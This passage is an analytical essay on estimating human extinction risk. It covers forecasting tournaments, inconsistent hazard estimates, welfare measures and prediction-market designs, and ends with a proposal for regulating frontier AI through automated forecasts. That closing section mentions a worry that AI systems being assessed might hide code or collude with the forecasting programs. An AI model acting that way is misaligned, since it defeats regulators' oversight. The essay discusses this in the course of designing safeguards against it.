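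### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest attempt to estimate both total risk and its parts. Its 169 forecasters were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning and, since nobody could check the long-range forecasts, rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

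According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for separate causes, which make it possible to check whether the parts add up to the whole:

| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
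|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these causes | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.47% |
| Total, as a separate question | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

By 2100, the named causes account for a little under half of the total risk. Some of the remaining gap, about 0.53 percentage points, probably comes from hazards not on the list, since it omits climate change and combinations of hazards.

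But the median estimate of total risk doesn't have to equal the sum of the medians for each hazard. Suppose one forecaster fears only AI, another only war and a third only plague, each at 3 percent. All three put total risk at 3 percent, so the median total is 3 percent. For each hazard, two of the three forecasters say zero, so all three medians are zero. The gap between the median total and the sum of the medians is 3 percentage points, even though nobody believes in any unnamed hazard. Beard and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers combine a median chance that a technology will arrive with a median chance that it will then kill everyone.

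The earlier dates also suggest that the gap is partly an artefact. The total is about seven times the sum of the parts for 2030 and 2050, but only about twice the sum for 2100. The missing figures for pathogens are unlikely to explain this, because the pathogen estimates are small even for 2100. If the gap consisted of risk from technologies that nobody has invented yet, we'd expect it to matter least in the first few years.

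The estimates for named hazards account for more of the total when the disaster is less extreme. The superforecasters put the chance that more than a tenth of humanity will die within a five-year period before 2100 at about 9 percent. Their figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes combine to nearly 8 percent. If unnamed hazards explained both this gap and the one for extinction, more than a third of unnamed catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with about one in seventeen of the named ones. That is possible, but it seems more likely that people struggle to give consistent answers about very small probabilities.

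In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director admits that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's forecasters, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would change the results enormously.

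The experts' estimates for individual hazards are harder to add because they come from different people. AI specialists put extinction from AI at 3 percent, and nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent. About 42 percent of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

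### One worldview in every estimate

Forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they believe the world to be. If so, this belief affects their estimates for named hazards as well as for the remainder, and adding a pessimist's estimates for AI, pathogens and nuclear war may count the same pessimism three times.

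This is the best evidence for the 2011 post's suspicion that general and specific judgements depend on each other. The link persisted after discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. Even the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

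The Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions and found no link between accuracy and views about extinction, but it did find errors about particular technologies. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper clean hydrogen and far more machines removing carbon dioxide from the air.

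The error about AI could matter for total risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Anyone who now thinks such AI is more likely to arrive by then than they did in 2022 might therefore raise their estimate of total risk, but the forecasters stopped updating theirs on 31 October 2022.

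Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also be right about extinction every year until extinction occurred.

A newer survey covers only the risk from advanced AI, and it doesn't settle how large that risk is. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that, of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded.

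### Whether the circle is vicious

For natural hazards, researchers can use estimates of the total risk and of individual risks to correct each other, because the two rest on separate evidence. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years. If each of them killed everyone, humanity would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of lasting 200,000 years. Scientists can infer from the survival record that humanity usually survives such eruptions, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after a very large one 74,000 years ago.

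Evidence about one hazard can also lower the estimate of total risk. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which implies a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now tracked about 95 percent of them, and Ord puts the chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

Forecasters' estimate of total risk has no comparable source, but it can still prompt a search for missing hazards. If forecasters put the total at 1 percent and the hazards they name add up to 0.47 percent, officials can ask them what they had in mind for the rest. The forecasters may have been thinking of climate change, a war that starts a plague, or nothing in particular. Any of these answers would be useful, even if the total is inaccurate.

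People can also find new hazards without estimating total risk. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Their analysis of the biology, done before anyone had made such an organism, led them to fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise the bacteria and that predators wouldn't eat them. An office that kept a table of risks could then have added a row for mirror bacteria and reduced the remainder for unknown hazards by whatever it had allowed for surprises of that sort.

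History suggests that the remainder should be large. On Ord's figures, natural hazards make up only about a thousandth of total risk, so a table drawn up a century ago would have had to include almost all of the risk he sees today in its remainder. This reasoning relies on Ord's estimates, and one century is a small sample. It is a reason to reject a remainder of zero, but officials can't use it to choose between 1 percent and 5 percent.

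Officials can make many decisions without knowing q, the risk from unnamed hazards. If those hazards are the same under two policies, expected welfare under both is multiplied by (1 − q), so the policies' ranking doesn't change. If q is 4 percent, policy A's expected welfare falls from 99 to about 95 and policy B's from 95.95 to about 92. The size of q matters more when officials decide how much to spend on safety, because a higher total risk shortens humanity's expected future.

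Unknown hazards matter most when a policy changes the risk they pose. A subsidy for a new branch of biology might leave every named risk as it was but raise the chance of an unimagined one. Officials cannot work out the size of that increase from the survival record or a list of hazards. They can reason from how often new technologies have turned out to be dangerous, and they can fund searches for dangers in advance, like the one biologists carried out on mirror bacteria. Their estimate will still rest on thin evidence, but they can make it without assuming the answer.

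## Writing estimated risk into the welfare measure

Nobody can record extinction after it happens, but living people can estimate how close it came. Hanson's own remedy in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* is for the agencies that measure welfare to also estimate the chances of destruction that humanity ran and escaped. The official figure would then average the welfare people actually had with the welfare associated with each kind of destruction, weighted by those chances.

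Let w be observed welfare, q the estimated chance that humanity would have been destroyed, and x the score that the legislature gives to destruction. With one kind of destruction, the agencies publish

M = (1 − q)w + qx

Traders can collect on a contract that pays M, because the agencies publish M only if there are survivors. If x is zero and the risk estimates are accurate, M is 99 under policy A and 95.95 under policy B, so traders who foresee these values rank A first. But if the agencies report a risk of 1 percent for both policies, M is 99 under A and 99.99 under B, and traders rank B first again.

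Hanson would consider leaving the estimates out if the resulting bias were small. When two policies differ by 1 percent in ordinary welfare, ignoring extinction reverses their ranking only if their extinction risks differ by more than about one percentage point. Few policies on schools or roads change the risk by nearly that much, so the agencies could estimate it only for policies that might.

### A market that forecasts its own forecasts

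Somebody has to supply q, and the market would be the cheapest source. Suppose each January the exchange settles last year's contracts on B's risk at the price of this year's contracts. Each year's price is then a forecast of the next year's. If nobody expects the price to change, the only condition on it is p = p, which any price satisfies.

Now suppose there is some chance L each year that the exchange settles the contracts on an outside judgement, J, such as the finding of a scientific commission. Otherwise it uses the market price as before. A steady price must then satisfy

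p = L × J + (1 − L) × p

which simplifies to p = J for any L above zero. The model is only an illustration, but in an ideal market even a small chance of consulting the commission is enough. This could make careful judgements affordable. An inquiry that costs $100 million and takes place once every twenty years, on average, costs $5 million a year.

Real traders would be slow to correct a wrong price if L were small. Let J be 5 percent, L 1 percent and the current price 10 percent. Someone who sells a one-dollar contract at 10 cents has to put up the other 90 cents, and she expects to gain a twentieth of a cent over the year. If the exchange settled bets in shares of a stock fund, as Hanson proposes, her stake would earn a return while she waited, but trading fees could still exceed her expected gain from the bet.

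The price could also stay too high because traders expect it to rise further. Someone who pays 10 cents breaks even on average if the price rises to about 10.05 cents when there is no inquiry. A bubble growing at this pace takes nearly 300 years to reach a dollar, where it has to burst. If L were 50 percent, it would have to reach a dollar within five years, and traders would have far more reason to doubt it.

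Even an ideal market only forecasts J, whatever traders believe about the real danger.

### Panels of later experts

A commission could estimate the risk decades later, when historians have read the secret archives and scientists know which technologies were dangerous. Manifold's play-money question *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* closes in 2100, when a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity was, at the start of 2024, to survive until then.

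Survivors have evidence that people in 2024 lacked, because their survival is a sign that the risk was low. The correction for this is based on a beta distribution, which uses two numbers, α and β, to describe uncertainty about a probability. Here they work like counts of earlier survivals and extinctions, and the estimated risk is β/(α + β). Surviving once more adds 1 to α, so the correction subtracts 1 from the panel's α before the question settles.

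The correction matters most when there is little evidence about the risk. With α at 19 and β at 1, the estimated risk is 5 percent, and surviving lowers it only to 4.8 percent. With α at 0.95 and β at 0.05, the estimate is also 5 percent but rests on very little evidence, so surviving halves it to 2.5 percent. An agency that omitted the correction could make policy B look half as dangerous as it did when the government had to choose.

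The question also takes the panel's median α and median β separately, which can distort the answer. Suppose that, after the correction, three experts give these numbers:

| Expert | α | β | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Physicist | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Biologist | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Medians of α and β | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |

Two of the three experts put the risk at 10 percent, but the medians imply about 1 percent. An agency should take the median of the experts' probabilities instead.

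Subtracting 1 from α removes the logical effect of having survived, but the experts may still feel that a danger that passed was never serious. Another question on the site would poll philosophers, superforecasters and AI professionals in 2100 on what chance of an AI catastrophe people should have estimated in 2023. One reader expected enormous hindsight bias, but another replied that people have managed to judge the danger of the Cuban missile crisis without it.

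Nobody can test these panels' estimates before 2100, and even then there will be no correct answer to compare them with. If every expert makes the same mistake, the exchange will pay the traders who predicted it.

### Forecasters who predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a financial reason to work hard on questions that nobody can settle. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

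Such a rule could reward laziness. Karger and his co-authors imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all build careful models and say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always builds a careful model, and everyone expects careful models to give the same answer, then Bob and Charlie can win only by building careful models too.

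An online experiment in June 2021 tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked later. It asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Members of one group could win a bonus for accuracy, and members of another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that a random draw would decide its bonuses. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

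These results are encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the matching group had to predict people who had a reason to predict the truth. Nobody on a panel about extinction could win such a prize.

Karger and colleagues also ran a tournament without that anchor. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, both on the current course and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. The teams largely agreed about the policies, but both greatly underestimated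 the number of deaths.

Their ranking is harder to check because the government never tried most of the policies in the form described. Later research found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, as the forecasters had predicted. However, several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked these as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but put the average difference at only 15 percent.

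One person can't easily correct a shared error under this rule. Suppose everyone on both teams puts B's extinction risk at 1 percent, and one forecaster then finds evidence that it is 5 percent. She loses money by saying so unless the other team's median also rises. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. But if the evidence is obscure and each has a 1 percent chance, the chance that all fifty miss it is about 60 percent. Anyone who finds it also has to persuade about half the team before the median moves.

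Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction, because it would let forecasters find out within days how well they had predicted the other team's forecasts, instead of waiting decades for an outcome. They call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they were shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that researchers can observe.

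The 2022 tournament on extinction rewarded long-range forecasts in a similar way, and the final estimates of its experts and superforecasters still differed widely. A legislature that used reciprocal scoring to obtain J would therefore influence J by choosing the forecasters.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs neither an outcome nor a second team. Forecasters report one at a time, each seeing all earlier reports. The market has a fixed probability of closing after each report. At 2 percent, it lasts fifty reports on average. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them gains money by moving the estimate towards the final report and loses money by moving it away.

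If a forecaster changes the estimated risk from a to b, and the final report is r, she receives

r × log(b/a) + (1 − r) × log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Suppose the latest estimate of B's risk is 1 percent and a biologist raises it to 5 percent. With natural logarithms and $1,000 per unit, she gains about $41 if the final report is 5 percent and loses about $25 if it is 1 percent. If everyone repeats the previous estimate, a and b are equal and the payment is zero.

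The last forecaster knows what the earlier ones reported and has information of her own, so her report can be used as a proxy for the truth. An early forecaster might try to mislead her, but if enough independent information arrives in between, it will outweigh one false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster gains by misreporting as long as everyone else is honest.

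The number of clues needed depends on how often they are right. If each forecaster has a clue that is right 70 percent of the time, the paper's formula gives 71 independent clues as enough to guarantee that an early forecaster expects the final report to lie, on average, within 0.1 percentage points of her own honest estimate. If clues are right only 51 percent of the time, the guarantee requires nearly 15,000 of them.

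The proof also assumes that all forecasters would agree if they had the same information, and that their clues are independent once the truth is fixed. Extinction forecasts fit these assumptions badly. Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement among participants in the 2022 tournament, and specialists in a new technology may all read the same few papers. If fifty of them rely on one flawed paper, the final report will contain its error, and the market will reward everyone who moved the estimate towards that error. Srinivasan and colleagues say that tests of this family of methods have been limited and the results mixed.

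No commission ever supplies J in such a market. The random closing resembles the chance L in the earlier illustration, but when the market closes, the exchange consults only another forecaster. The process reduces to the empty equation p = p except to the extent that forecasters use separate knowledge about the world.

### Argument markets

The "argument markets" mentioned in *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* could also supply J, but the post gives no rule for paying participants and reports no trials. The blogger hoped to describe the idea in later posts.

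Any such market would need a way to decide which argument had won. If the participants decided, a mistaken argument that convinced all of them would win. If referees decided, they would be the sort of "priesthood" the blogger wanted to avoid, and their verdict would be another version of J.

### Whether a poor estimate is better than none

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are highly misleading and far too unreliable to be useful to governments. This objection would apply to any J that relied on those forecasts.

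If a legislature responded by leaving extinction out of the measure, it would be ranking policies as if they all carried the same risk. That is also an estimate, and a bad one for A and B. Unreliable figures do the most damage when the choice is close. An agency can rank B below A without knowing whether B's risk is 3 percent or 8 percent, but if it can't tell whether B is more dangerous than A, it shouldn't use its figures to choose between them.

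### Pressure on the estimators

Lowering B's estimated risk by one percentage point raises its measured welfare by about one point, as much as B's whole advantage over A in ordinary welfare. A company that profits from B might find it cheaper to influence the agency than to make the policy safer.

Hanson gave reasons to worry about such an agency when he first proposed futarchy in 2000. He complained that academic advisers have little direct incentive to be right, and that the experts who select them have little incentive to choose well. He also cited case studies in which governments used academic experts to legitimise decisions they had already made. His own proposal for dealing with extinction gives an important role to people in much the same position.

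Traders would at least take the danger of capture into account. Suppose they see an even chance that B's backers will get the agency to report 1 percent instead of 5. B's contract is then worth about 98, halfway between 95.95 and 99.99, so A, at 99, still wins. B wins only if traders put the chance of capture above about 75 percent.

An agency that plays down every danger by the same proportion does less harm than one that favours a particular policy. If it reports half of each true risk, A still scores higher than B, at 99.5 to about 98.5. The ranking reverses only when the agency reports less than about a quarter of each risk.

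Hanson argues that nobody can get a policy adopted by bidding up its price. If the backers of every proposed stadium bid up its expected profits, speculators who know how profitable stadiums usually are will sell until the prices fall back on average. But they can sell confidently only because accountants will eventually count the profits. If contracts depend on an agency's opinion, the backers can try to change that opinion, and speculators who expect them to succeed will buy too.

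Legislators can make capture harder. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams, since friends on different teams could agree on an answer. A legislature could also choose the dates of inquiries at random and draw the members by lot from a large pool, so lobbyists would not know when to act or whom to approach. These measures would not help if the whole pool came from a profession that stood to gain from the policy.

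### When conditional prices mislead about causes

Even with perfect estimates of risk, conditional markets can lead to the wrong policy, because their prices can reflect correlation rather than causation. Karger and colleagues give the example of a law that requires face masks. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the law passes, because a government is more likely to pass it when many people are dying.

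The same mistake could make a government reject protection against extinction. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that terrorists are developing an engineered plague. The extinction risk is 10 percent if they are and 1 percent if they aren't, and a defence programme would halve it in either case. Because ministers have secret intelligence, they would adopt the programme 90 percent of the time if the threat were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't.

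If the ministers adopt the programme, traders should conclude that the threat has an even chance of being real, which implies an extinction risk of 2.75 percent. If the ministers reject it, traders should conclude that the threat is almost certainly absent, which implies a risk of about 1.1 percent. The conditional markets therefore make the programme appear to more than double the risk, when it actually halves it.

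Under Hanson's proposal to let prices make the decision, adopting a policy would no longer reveal the ministers' secrets, but it could still reveal what other traders know. Suppose policies C and D both yield ordinary welfare of 100. C has an extinction risk of 2 percent, so its expected welfare is 98. D is equally likely to carry no risk or a 5 percent risk, so its expected welfare is 97.5.

A trader thinks there is an even chance that someone will discover D's true risk before trading ends, and she expects the government to adopt D unless the news is bad. If the news is bad, the exchange refunds her money, so she can ignore that possibility. She therefore values the contract on D at about 98.3, more than the contract on C, even though D is the worse policy on present evidence. This distortion shrinks as the end of trading approaches, because there is less time for a discovery. It could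 still affect the decision under Hanson's cautious test, which uses prices averaged over two weeks.

A government could keep the prices informative by choosing some policies at random, which would break the link between adoption and hidden information. But adopting B instead of A by lottery in one decision out of a hundred would add an average of 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk to each decision.

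Panels avoid the difficulty if officials ask them directly what a policy would cause. In the COVID-19 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked how many people would die if the government introduced a policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. They subtracted the answer from the forecast of deaths without the policy. The forecasters did not have to consider what adoption would reveal about the epidemic, and they could answer even if the government never adopted the policy.

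Hanson's agencies could use a similar method afterwards, adjusting welfare only for the risk a policy had added or removed. In the plague example, they would credit the programme with removing five percentage points of risk if the threat was real and half a point if it wasn't. Traders would then see a benefit in both cases. But the agencies would have to estimate how dangerous the world would have been without the programme, so the welfare measure would depend even more on their judgement.

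### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Governments could also act on estimates of catastrophic risk without putting them into a welfare measure. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) proposes this for companies developing the most advanced AI systems. A government agency or an outside contractor would build several forecasting programs from these systems and give them access to the companies' code, research notes and training records. Each program would estimate the chances of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the companies continued as planned.

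If the estimates rose above a threshold, regulators would pause further development. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period. This rule in effect caps risk, and regulators would have to set the cap. Abaluck considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but leaves the exact threshold to further analysis because even a modest risk might justify a pause.

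The forecasting questions have to be as precise as contracts on an exchange. In one example, a company releases a future model before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The question is whether an incident in which that model played a substantial part will kill at least a million people by June 2029.

Regulators would also need a rule for combining separate dangers. Abaluck mentions using the largest one, but this could seriously understate the total risk. If ten independent disasters each have a 4 percent chance of happening, the largest risk is 4 percent, while the chance of at least one disaster is about 34 percent.

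Abaluck would check the programs' general accuracy on events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as product releases, results on standard tests and minor security failures. By his analysis, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters, so he would add superforecasters' forecasts until the programs matched them. Accuracy on frequent events would still be weak evidence of accuracy on extinction, for the same reason that the 2022 tournament's short-term results could not settle its disagreement about the long term.

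Capture takes a different form here, because a company that wants to avoid a pause can hide information from the programs. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines, loss of permission to develop or release models, and criminal liability for serious concealment. He also worries that the AI systems being assessed might hide code or collude with the programs. His precautions include using programs from several developers and not telling companies which programs the regulator has chosen. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code.

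The forecasts assume that work continues, so a pause does not make them wrong. But the causal problem can return if regulators will permit a release only when later forecasts are reassuring. Suppose a program estimates in January how dangerous a release in June would be. Under that rule, a June release would be a sign that the danger had turned out to be low, so the January estimate could be low even if the model looked dangerous in January. To avoid this, regulators would have to ask what would happen if the company released the model regardless of later forecasts.

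Abaluck acknowledges that regulators ideally need to know how each possible intervention would change the risk. He expects forecasts of those changes to depend heavily on the intervention's details. Regulators could learn from his simpler forecasts that some action was necessary, but not which action to take.
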